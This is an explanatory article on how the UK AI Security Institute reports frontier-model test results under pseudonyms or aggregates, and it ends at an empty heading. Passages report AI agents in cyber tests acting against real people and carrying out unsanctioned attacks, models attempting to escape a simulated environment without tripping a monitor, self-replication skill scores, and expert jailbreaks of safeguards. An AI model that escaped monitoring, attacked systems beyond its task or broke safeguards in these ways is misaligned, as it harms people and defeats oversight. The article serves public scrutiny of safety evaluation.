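# How the UK AI Security Institute reports test results without naming the models

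## The institute, its access to models and its rules on publication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, for abilities that could endanger national security or the public. Some of this work is pre-deployment testing, in which developers voluntarily give AISI access to a model before releasing it. AISI publishes some of its findings. It sometimes names the model, but at other times it uses a label such as "Purple" or "Model B", combines several models' scores into a trend, or refers only to "a model". Readers of these unnamed results learn that some leading AI system has a dangerous ability or a weak defence, but not whose system it is.

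### A testing body without legal powers

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. In November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government made the Taskforce permanent and called it the AI Safety Institute. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published the founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper gives the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

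On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and narrowed its remit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said AISI would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). AISI's website still describes it as a DSIT directorate, with over 100 technical staff.

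According to its founding paper, AISI is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to compel companies to share models for testing and relies on their goodwill. The arrangement began when leading AI companies promised the Taskforce "priority access" to their systems. In the founding paper, the government said only that it would seek the same access for the new institute.

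In November 2024 AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to put the organisation on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. In 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still asking for statutory powers for model access. Its *Guardrails for growth* counted the lack of these powers among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

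Events in autumn 2026 had already supported the committee's view. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The Trump administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph account in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A US official gave the security of American systems as the reason for the request. That reason was unrelated to AISI's publications, so it does not support the argument that AISI keeps its access by not naming models.

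### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI described its working methods in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Before staff have access to a model, they design the tests, write down how they will score them, and draft the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. They call this preregistration, after the scientific practice of fixing a study's design in advance. The practical reason is that a developer may be about to release the model, which may leave no time to check the quality of a test invented on the spot.

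At this stage, AISI already uses code names to protect commercially sensitive information. It gives one to each main AI company and another to each pre-deployment exercise, and uses both in its communications about testing so that people outside the testing team do not learn what is going on. AISI does not connect these code names with the labels in its public documents, and there is no reason to assume that they are the same.

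The developer then grants access. AISI asks for both the public version of the model and a "helpful only" version, which complies with requests that the public version would refuse. It also asks to be able to switch off safeguards (the developer's measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests) and to train the model further on particular tasks. It wants regular conversations with the developer's own testers, including about their internal results. AISI wants to find the most a model can do, since an attacker might get around the safeguards later. It has also considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and are similar enough to the final one. The model AISI tests may therefore differ from the one the public uses, even when AISI publishes its name.

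The tests themselves cover four areas: misuse (mainly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society such as manipulation, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. AISI's plan was to work through them in tiers:

- Light testing is automated. Sets of questions and tasks run within a few days, and the whole process, with checks and reporting, takes one to two weeks.
- Standard testing adds manual work over one to two weeks, including some attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour. A sign in the light tests that the model has moved past earlier ones in a worrying area triggers it.
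- Elevated testing takes several weeks. It brings in full teams of experts and can include studies that measure whether people with the model do better at a harmful task than people with only a search engine.

AISI called the tiers a work in progress and an ideal, so they describe what it intends to do more than what it does each time. Testing models also carries risks. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response, and announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation could resume.

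AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before a model is released, while there is still time to fix its safeguards. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes continuing voluntary collaborations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer may not see everything, since AISI wants to avoid revealing its full testing methods. In 2024, AISI was also still working out how to tell a company about findings with national security implications. Findings also go to national security officials and to counterparts abroad, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

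The developer knows which model AISI has tested, and officials presumably do too, since they could do little with a warning about an unidentified system. Publication comes last, if at all, and the published finding may not name the model.

AISI may also publish nothing about a test, not even that it took place. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" or on which models it can access, and cited commercial and security sensitivities. AISI aimed to publish results where those sensitivities allowed.

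### What AISI has promised to publish

The closest thing to a publication policy is the approach to evaluations that the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out on 9 February 2024. AISI said it would aim to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on information that is proprietary, sensitive or relevant to national security. It would keep the details of its methods confidential, because someone who knew them could manipulate the outcome. It would not designate any system as "safe".

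This commits AISI to very little, because it is only an aim, and AISI set no size for the portion and no timetable. It did not define "proprietary" or "sensitive", or say whether a developer has a veto. Most importantly, it did not mention model names. "Proprietary" could cover a name in some cases, because the existence of an unreleased model, or the fact that a company has handed it over, may be commercially sensitive. That argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can already use.

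In November 2024, after AISI had evaluated 16 models, Ilott and Leung repeated its refusal to call any system safe. They wrote that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses the safety of a particular model. This refusal could be a reason to withhold names, because a company might well advertise a good score as official approval if its model were named. But neither the 2024 policy nor the first-year statement makes this argument. Ilott and Leung did say that AISI cannot release all its results, since they often contain sensitive material. A disclaimer beside a named score would make clear that the score is not a certificate, while still letting readers know which model was tested.

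In December 2025, AISI released its Frontier AI Trends Report, a public overview of two years of testing. It had evaluated more than 30 models by then but had published only a small portion of its results. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* introduced the overview. "So far," AISI wrote, "we've primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies." AISI had decided that the public also needed accessible information about frontier AI, and the report included a selection of aggregated results.

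In the institute's founding paper, the government wrote of its role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". It argued for the institute partly on the grounds that most evaluations took place inside the AI companies, where neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. AISI has gone a long way towards fixing this for the government, but outsiders still cannot verify a score when the model is unnamed and the method is confidential.

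The government did not promise in the founding paper to publish everything. It said that the institute would share findings "appropriately" with several audiences, including the public. "Publicly accountable" could also mean accountable through ministers and Parliament, which wouldn't require a public league table of models. But Parliament would still need to be able to find out what the institute is doing, and in the January 2026 answer the government withheld from it even the list of models that AISI could test. That answer is hard to reconcile with either meaning of the phrase.

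### Four ways to publish a result

AISI's published findings take four forms, which differ in how much a reader can do with them.

Some AISI reports name the model tested. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026), AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model it had tested before public release, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulated cyber exercises more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. When the model is named, customers can act on the finding and journalists can put it to the company. The test conditions matter as much as the name. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warned that the scores do not reflect performance with those safeguards in place.

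A pseudonym replaces a model's name with a label that refers to the same model throughout a publication. Readers can compare models, or follow one model from a chemistry test to a cyber test, but cannot connect them to products. AISI used pseudonyms in its first published model results, in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted that AISI declined to say which companies' models it had tested.

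An aggregate combines results from several models into one figure or trend, without showing how each model performed. Narayan (2026) gave Parliament an example in *Artificial intelligence update* in September 2026. In AISI's tests since late 2024, frontier models had managed increasingly long cyber tasks, and the length they could handle reliably was doubling every five months. This trend helps a government plan its cyber defences by showing how fast the threat is growing, but it doesn't help someone choose between two models, because a safe model and an unsafe one can be part of the same trend.

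The fourth form is no identification at all, as in the February 2024 policy document. AISI had asked "an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots) for career advice for a teenager interested in French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. Elsewhere in the document, AISI reported that users had broken an LLM's safeguards immediately with basic prompting. Without labels, readers can't tell whether this was the same model or how many models the document covers. Pseudonyms would have made this clear without revealing whose models they were.

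AISI appears to have published no rule for when it will use each form. The 2024 policy, the first-year statement and the December 2025 announcement do not contain one. AISI may have an internal rule, or its agreements with developers may settle the matter case by case. The public has only the general list of restrictions from 2024 and the minister's reference to commercial and security sensitivities, and these explain less than they seem to. AISI left out the model's name in the career-advice test even though the test involved no evident national security secret.

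## Colour names for five models in May 2024

By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had published only short case studies of its testing. On 20 May 2024, the day before the AI Seoul Summit began, it released selected results from a larger testing exercise in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update* (AISI, 2024). It called the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them, and said only that they were large language models from "major labs" that the public was already using. AISI presented itself as the first government-backed body in the world to reveal such results, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*.

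AISI ran the tests in April 2024 as a baseline exercise, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By then it had also tested a frontier model before release, but it did not include those results, so it was not using the colours to hide an unreleased product. It attacked the models' safeguards through the standard programming interface, which required no special access. The post says that the "models are anonymised" but does not explain why. AISI may have wanted to stay on good terms with companies whose future models it hoped to test.

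### What AISI measured

The cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. AISI took 83 from a public competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students, and experts wrote another 10 privately. Each model had three attempts at a challenge and passed if any of them succeeded. The most capable models solved more than half of the school-level challenges. At university level, models could sometimes work out what a finished program does, but they made no progress on other kinds of problem.

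AISI included private challenges because the public ones might have been in the models' training data, and a good score could then come from memory. The models did about as well on the private set, so AISI thought this unlikely, but ten challenges is a small sample for that conclusion.

For chemistry and biology, AISI used over 600 private questions written by experts. The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and ways to automate or outsource biological work. AISI compared the models with human experts who had PhDs or relevant work experience. These experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Red, Purple and Blue performed about as well as they did, and Green was marginally weaker. Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the experts and the other models.

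Yellow's result is less certain than it looks. Yellow fell behind on partial answers, and the language model AISI used to grade the answers often disagreed with human graders about what counted as partly correct. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.52 between the model grader and the humans, compared with 0.8 among the humans.

AISI also gave some models software tasks to complete without human help. Short tasks would take an expert engineer less than an hour, and long ones could take more than four hours, up to 20. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. Green completed under 10% of the short tasks. AISI contradicts itself about Green. It says that Purple, Green and Blue all attempted both kinds of task, but also that it did not assess Green on the long ones. It reports no long-task score for Green, which fits the second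 statement.

In the safeguards tests, AISI asked the models harmful questions, some from the public HarmBench set and some from a private one. It recorded how often each model complied, first without an attack on its safeguards and then with one. Without an attack, most models complied fairly rarely, but Green complied with up to 28% of the private questions. The lowest rate on those questions was 8%, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. With an attack, every model complied at least once in five attempts for almost every question.

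The five-attempt figure describes a persistent attacker. On a single attempt, compliance with the private questions ranged from 56% to 100%, according to Data Phoenix's reading of the results. That range is weak evidence of which model had the best safeguards, because AISI developed a separate attack for each model and some attacks may have been better than others. The figures without an attack are a fairer basis for comparing the models.

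AISI also checked whether a model under attack still gave accurate answers. It asked harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy. It therefore inferred that the answers to harmful questions might be accurate too, though it did not measure that directly.

### Following one colour through the tests

The colours let readers build a profile of each model. Green's results show that a weaker model is not necessarily safer. It scored marginally below the experts in science and did poorly on software tasks, but in tests without attacks on the safeguards, it complied with harmful questions more often than any other model.

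Purple matched the experts in science overall. It beat them on advanced biology questions that called for ideas, where it combined specialist knowledge with creative suggestions for experiments. It was also one of the two best models on short software tasks. But AISI's attack got past its safeguards on almost every question. Purple is arguably the more worrying of the two, since an attacker who got past its safeguards would have more capable help.

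| Model | Chemistry and biology | Software tasks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Level with experts overall, better on some advanced biology | 20–40% of short tasks, no long ones | Complied with almost every question under attack |
| Blue | Level with experts | 20–40% of short tasks, no long ones | Complied with almost every question under attack |
| Green | Marginally below experts | Under 10% of short tasks | Complied with up to 28% of private questions without an attack, and almost every question under attack |
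| Red | Level with experts | No result | Complied with almost every question under attack |
| Yellow | More partial or incomplete answers than experts | No result | No result |

Aggregate results would have hidden these profiles. If AISI had written only that one model in four complied with 28% of the private harmful questions, and that one in three completed under 10% of the short software tasks, both statements would have been true, but readers could not have known that they described the same model. The labels matter less where all the models did equally badly, as they did under attack.

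The gaps in the table show how many models each headline claim is based on. AISI wrote that "all tested LLMs" were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the safeguards of five models were ineffective. But AISI had reported safeguards results for only four models, leaving out Yellow. Computer Weekly reported that none of the models could do longer and more complex tasks without human oversight, a finding based only on Purple and Blue. AISI said it had concentrated on the most capable models for some problems, but it did not say which colours those were or why Yellow was missing from the safeguards results.

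### Five models or four?

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had reported results for four large language models from major companies. It did not explain why it said four rather than five.

AISI does not seem to have corrected the May post. The number of models is five both in the copy that the news service MLex captured on the day of publication and in the version on AISI's website. AISI also probably did not leave out a model from a smaller developer, since the post describes all five as coming from major labs.

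The best explanation for AISI's later count of four models is that it was counting those in the safeguards results, and perhaps the cyber results. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that AISI had tested four of the five models against jailbreaks, and counted four in the cyber results too. Data Phoenix also counted four in the cyber results, although AISI wrote that each model took the cyber challenges. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* described tests of four undisclosed models and did not mention a fifth.

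This would make Yellow the model missing from the count, at least for safeguards. But this is a guess, and the October post may simply be wrong. If both posts had named the models, readers could have checked by comparing the lists.

### What readers still could not do

A business choosing a chatbot could learn from the May results not to rely on built-in safeguards. Cybersecurity Dive, which writes for technology buyers, similarly said that vendors' efforts alone would not protect companies. But buyers could not identify Green, which answered more than a quarter of one set of harmful questions without any attack, so a company might already have been paying for it without knowing.

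Readers also could not use the results to check a particular developer's claims, because AISI had declined to say whose models it tested. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* noted that the versions were unknown too. TechRadar's *AI guardrails can be easily beaten, even if you don't mean to* compared the findings with assurances from OpenAI, Meta and Google about their safety measures. That comparison casts doubt on the industry in general, but any of the three companies could reply that its own model was not among the five.

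Naming the models allows a much more pointed comparison. *AI guardrails tumble* (Wright, 2024) reported AISI's findings together with a study led by researchers at Flinders University, who had asked chatbots for health disinformation. Several chatbots, including ChatGPT running GPT-4, refused only 5% of the time. Claude 2 refused every request, even when the researchers tried to get past its safeguards. A reader of that study could ask OpenAI why its model did so much worse than Anthropic's.

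AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model, so that the developer could assess and improve the model's safety. This was probably the most practical use of the results, and it did not depend on publishing a name. But the public could not see whether Green's developer had fixed anything. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings.

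Outside researchers could repeat part of the test, but they could not know whether they were using the same models. Of the 105 cyber challenges, 95 came from public competitions, and HarmBench was also public. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* describes the recent release, under an open licence, of Inspect, the software AISI used to run its evaluations. A researcher could run the public challenges on any model available at the time, but could not tell which of AISI's scores, if any, belonged to that model. If the researcher's result differed from AISI's, the cause might be an error by AISI or a different model.

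*Cybench* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, appeared three months later. It tested eight leading models on 40 professional-level cyber challenges and published the results under the models' names, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. It also criticised AISI's cyber tests because they were not open source and others could not readily run them. This criticism is fair for the 10 private challenges but less so for the rest. AISI had a good reason to keep those 10 private, since a published challenge can end up in training data, but withholding the models' names did nothing to prevent that.

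The names also matter for tracking progress. AISI said in October 2024 that it tests public models partly to have a baseline for judging newer ones. Its staff can make that comparison because they know which model each colour stands for, but the public cannot. In April 2026 AISI published a chart of cyber scores for named models going back to November 2022. Some of the five models from 2024 may well be on it, but readers cannot match them to their colours.

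The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but that protection still varied across companies. Readers who remembered Green's 28% also could not tell whether its developer was now among the companies with stronger or weaker protection.

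## How the Frontier AI Trends Report combines results

In May 2024, AISI could identify each of its five models by a colour. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 frontier systems, and most charts in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) replace the colours with a line showing the best result so far. The models were mainly large language models released between 2022 and October 2025, plus some open-source models for comparison, according to the report's web version.

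AISI states in the appendix, "We do not label specific models or companies." It explains there that it wanted to illustrate high-level trends, not "to benchmark or compare specific models or developers". AISI gave less explanation for the colours in 2024, but it still doesn't say why one report could not do both. The UK government's factsheet gave transparency and better public understanding as reasons for publishing. A report without names can serve those aims for people who want to know how fast AI is advancing, but not for those who want to know about the products they use.

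### From ten attempts to one score

AISI usually gave each model ten attempts at each task. If the model succeeded three times, its success rate on that task was 0.3. AISI then averaged the success rates across all the tasks in a test to get the model's score, so each task counted equally.

For chemistry and biology questions, AISI reported a model's score relative to that of human experts. The experts averaged 38% on the biology set, so a model that beat them by 60% would score about 61%. For laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment), AISI had language models grade each answer out of ten. A score below five meant the protocol lacked something essential.

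Each score is uncertain, partly because a different set of tasks could have produced a different result. AISI drew error bars based on the standard error:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the task success rates, which measures how widely they vary, and n is the number of tasks. Suppose a model attempts five tasks ten times each and succeeds 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 times. Its success rates are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so its score is 60%. The standard deviation is about 0.32, and dividing that by √5 gives a standard error of about 0.14. The chart would show 60% with a bar reaching 14 percentage points in each direction.

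With 100 tasks and the same spread of success rates, the bar would shrink to about 3 points. Giving the model 100 attempts at each of the five tasks would help much less, because n is the number of tasks, not attempts. The formula also treats the tasks as independent. If several of them depend on the same trick, a model that can do the trick will pass them all, and the real uncertainty will be larger than the bar shows.

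The bars also leave out the effect of the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. When AISI improved the scaffold of one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A gap of that size between two models could therefore come from a scaffold that suits one of them better.

AISI warned readers not to read too much into small differences between scores. That is sensible advice for anyone who has only the chart, but AISI has the results for each task. If a second model succeeded one time fewer than the first on each of the five tasks above, it would score 50% and the two error bars would overlap, even though it did worse on every task. A table of results by task would show this. Uncertainty is therefore a weak reason to withhold the models' names, though it does justify caution about ranking them.

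### The best-so-far line

After scoring the models, AISI placed them on a chart by release date and drew a line through the records. This best-so-far line is what mathematicians call a running maximum:

M(t) = the highest score among models released by date t

The line steps up when a new model beats every earlier one and otherwise stays flat. The example below uses six invented scores from three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar.

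| Release date | Model | Score | Best-so-far line |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Alder 1 | 20% | 20% |
| April 2024 | Birch 1 | 35% | 35% |
| July 2024 | Cedar 1 | 12% | 35% |
| November 2024 | Alder 2 | 50% | 50% |
| March 2025 | Birch 2 | 30% | 50% |
| June 2025 | Cedar 2 | 18% | 50% |

The line rises from 20% to 35% and then to 50%. Cedar's two models are far behind the others throughout, and Birch's second model does worse than its first, but removing those three models from the data would not change the line. In June 2025 the line is at 50%, while the average score of the three developers' newest models is about 33%.

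A running maximum also tends to slightly overstate the leading model's ability. If several models are about equally good, the one with the highest score was probably also lucky, and its score stays on the line until another model beats it. Making ten attempts per task reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Each step on a best-so-far line is a single model's score, not a pooled score, although AISI calls its results "aggregated". AISI removes the model's name from the chart but leaves its release date, so a reader who knows when companies released their models can use the date to help guess which model it is.

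### Charts that show individual models

Several other charts show models or companies separately, with or without labels. One has a row for each model's results in a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack in stages. Another compares the five best models, labelled Models A to E, on self-replication skills. A chart on political persuasion includes three commercial models, labelled A to C, and one on safeguards sorts models by company, from Provider A to Provider F.

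These letters are less useful than the colour labels AISI used in May 2024, which stayed with the same model from test to test. In the Trends Report, "model A" is an open-source model in one persuasion chart and a closed-source model in the next. Readers therefore cannot assume that Model A is the same model in the self-replication and safeguards charts, and cannot combine any model's results across the report. AISI could have fixed this by using the same labels throughout, without revealing any more names.

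AISI also left model names off two charts that do not use its own test results. The charts estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and METR, a non-profit that tests them. Both organisations publish their results under the models' names, so AISI was not protecting anything confidential. AISI applied its rule to charts of how models performed, but not to every mention of a company. Another chart names Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and tracks complaints on a Reddit forum for its users when the service went down.

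### When the tested version is not the public one

Facts in the appendix could also support a technical case for leaving out names. AISI tested checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. It received some before public release, and some had different safeguards from the public version. If AISI published the score of one of these checkpoints under a product's name, customers might think the score described the product they were using.

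AISI lists these facts near its rule on names but does not present them as the reason for the rule. Different safeguards could make a jailbreak result quite misleading, but they matter less for a test of what a model can do once an attacker has beaten its safeguards. The facts are also a weak argument for withholding the name of any model that AISI tested in its public version.

AISI's later work shows that it can name a model and explain the difference between versions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the model, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that this checkpoint had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts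 are few, so part of that improvement may be luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed a second cyber range, which no model had done before. Readers could make sense of both results because AISI told them that the results came from different checkpoints.

AISI dated each model by its first release, even though it tested later checkpoints of some models from before 2025. It warned that this could make progress look slower than it was. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2023 that would have scored 10%, and AISI tests an improved version that scores 20%. The chart would show 20% in March 2023. If the best model reaches 50% two years later, the rise would look like 30 points when it was 40. Because the report omits model names and checkpoint dates, outside researchers cannot tell which points are affected or correct for this.

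### What the trends show

The method's main product is a record of how quickly the best models improved. These are the main results from AISI:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber task that a model has an even chance of completing | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (third quarter of 2025) |
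| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, relative to experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |

The first row measures tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could handle was doubling about every eight months, or growing almost threefold each year. It called eight months an upper bound, so the doubling time could have been shorter.

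The rise from about 10% to 50% on apprentice-level tasks is clear, but AISI defines the level in two different ways. Its summary describes these tasks as needing less than a year of experience. The glossary implies a higher level of skill, since it defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience in cyber security.

The self-replication tests cover skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. The 60% score comes from 11 of AISI's 20 tests of this kind, all of them simpler than the real tasks. It measures skill, not how likely a model is to attempt self-replication, and AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.

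AISI also gave the top score for each stage of self-replication. The best result was 84% for obtaining computing power and 46% for copying a model onto it. Different models may have set these records, so a reader who combines the scores could imagine a model better than any that exists.

AISI's later measurements soon made several of these findings outdated. In December 2025 it was still news that a model had completed any expert-level cyber task. By April 2026 Mythos Preview was succeeding at such tasks 73% of the time. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. It didn't publish this estimate until May, so for about three months the public had only the older figure of eight months. By then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster trend.

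The new estimate used a stricter standard, requiring a model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. That does not explain the change, because AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months under both standards. AISI also checked whether the result depended on any one model, and leaving out a single model moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Those figures do not include the two newest models.

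The faster figure has its own weaknesses. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models completed nearly all of them. When models approach full marks, a best-so-far line flattens even if the models keep improving. The result also depends on how much text a model may process during a task. AISI kept that limit low to compare models over time, and acknowledged that this understates what the newest ones can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that raising such limits also changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

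The Trends Report put the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 8 months, based on outside data about general ability. In its own cyber tests, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By July 2026 it had found a gap of 4 to 7 months for two newer models, which it named as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro even though it was still studying a trend.

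### Questions a trend can and cannot answer

A best-so-far line suits a government planning its cyber defences, because attackers can choose the strongest model. The line may overstate the danger if the developer restricts access to that model, but it is a reasonable level to prepare for. It also shows when AI first passed a milestone such as the experts' average score.

The line cannot show how many developers have reached that level. In the invented example, only Alder has a model at 50%, but the line would look the same if Birch and Cedar had reached 49%. The difference matters for policy because a government might be able to agree on safeguards with one company, but would probably need rules for the whole industry if three had equally dangerous models.

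The report's text partly fills this gap. It says that two models had scored over 60% on the self-replication tasks by summer 2025, so the best model was not alone at that level. It also says that every frontier model AISI now tests beats human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which no model had done before mid-2024. That statement covers the weakest model as well as the strongest. Neither statement names a model, and AISI could have added a similar one to every chart.

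For safeguards, AISI compared pairs of unnamed systems and did not draw a best-so-far line. In one pair, the newer model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as the older one. A best-so-far line would be unsuitable here because it would show the strongest defence, while an attacker looks for the weakest one among models that are capable enough.

Because the lines combine results across models, they do not help readers choose between products or question a particular company. AISI had the scores that would have allowed this for many of the models, since it needed them to draw the lines.

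### One edition so far

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) released the report, it said it aimed to publish regular editions. Almost a year later, in late November 2026, its list of posts did not include a second edition, and on 2 December its website still directed visitors to the first. It is too early to say whether AISI will keep its rule on naming models in the next edition.

AISI's other publications suggest that the rule against naming models was specific to this report rather than a general policy on trends. For instance, AISI's April 2026 chart of cyber scores names the models, though it covers much the same period as the Trends Report.

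The closest thing to a successor to the Trends Report is *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It studies whether people and monitoring software can still catch AI agents that do something undesirable, and finds that this is becoming harder in several ways. It covers only one of the many subjects in the Trends Report, and it names most of the models. It calls the newest one only DERWENT and does not disclose its developer, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In one test, models tried to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment without setting off an alarm. DERWENT succeeded in 32% of the attempts it carried out, compared with 45% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and under 15% for earlier models. Readers can therefore compare DERWENT with named competitors without knowing who developed it.

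## Comparing safeguards without saying whose they are

The best-known safeguards result in the Trends Report comes from tests of two leading AI systems, which AISI calls Model A and Model B. AISI's testers looked for a universal jailbreak in each, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes for Model A and over 7 hours for Model B, which came out six months later. AISI puts the difference at roughly 40 times.

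### What AISI timed

The testers were experts posing as attackers, and the requests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. AISI measured how long a tester took to develop an attack that made the model comply at a high rate with requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The finished attacks succeeded 98% of the time on Model A and 89% on Model B, close enough that it makes sense to compare the effort behind them.

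But on Model A the testers found and applied an already public vulnerability, while on Model B they had to develop a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore doesn't include the work of first discovering the vulnerability, and the ratio would be smaller if AISI's testers had started from nothing both times. The comparison is still a reasonable measure of the danger, because real attackers can use public attacks too.

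AISI gives one time for each system, so luck may explain part of the gap, though hardly all of it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Xander Davies (2025) called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. He also said the team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve. If the team was more skilled by the time it tested Model B, the 40-fold figure understates how much stronger Model B's safeguards were.

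The times are also weak evidence of what a novice could do. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack on Model B. It warns that even when a model complies with a harmful request, its answer can be inaccurate or unusable by a novice.

### One developer or two?

The 40-fold difference is still hard to interpret without knowing who made the two systems. If one developer made both, it greatly strengthened its safeguards in six months. If they came from different developers, the figure may mostly reflect a difference between the companies that already existed when Model A came out.

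Alder and Birch, two of the invented developers from the earlier example, show the problem. Suppose that Alder made Model A and Birch made Model B. A fair test of progress would need four measurements, and the published comparison would supply two:

| Developer | Earlier system | System released six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 minutes (Model A) | Not published |
| Birch | Not published | Over 7 hours (Model B) |

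Birch's earlier system might also have taken 7 hours to break, and Alder's later one might still take 10 minutes. The published result would look the same even though neither company had improved.

This worry is realistic, because AISI also found that two recent systems from different providers differed about tenfold on the same kind of biological request. If Model A and Model B came from companies whose safeguards differed that much, the difference between the companies would account for a factor of 10, and progress over time for only a factor of 4.

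The two readings also lead to different policies. A 40-fold improvement by one developer would show that a company can fix weak safeguards within months, so a government could reasonably ask the others to do the same. A difference between two companies would show that strong safeguards are possible, but not how quickly a company that lacks them could catch up.

AISI could have resolved this without naming anyone by saying whether the same developer made both systems. That would have made the names slightly easier to guess, but readers would have known what the number measured.

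### How two systems became "model generations"

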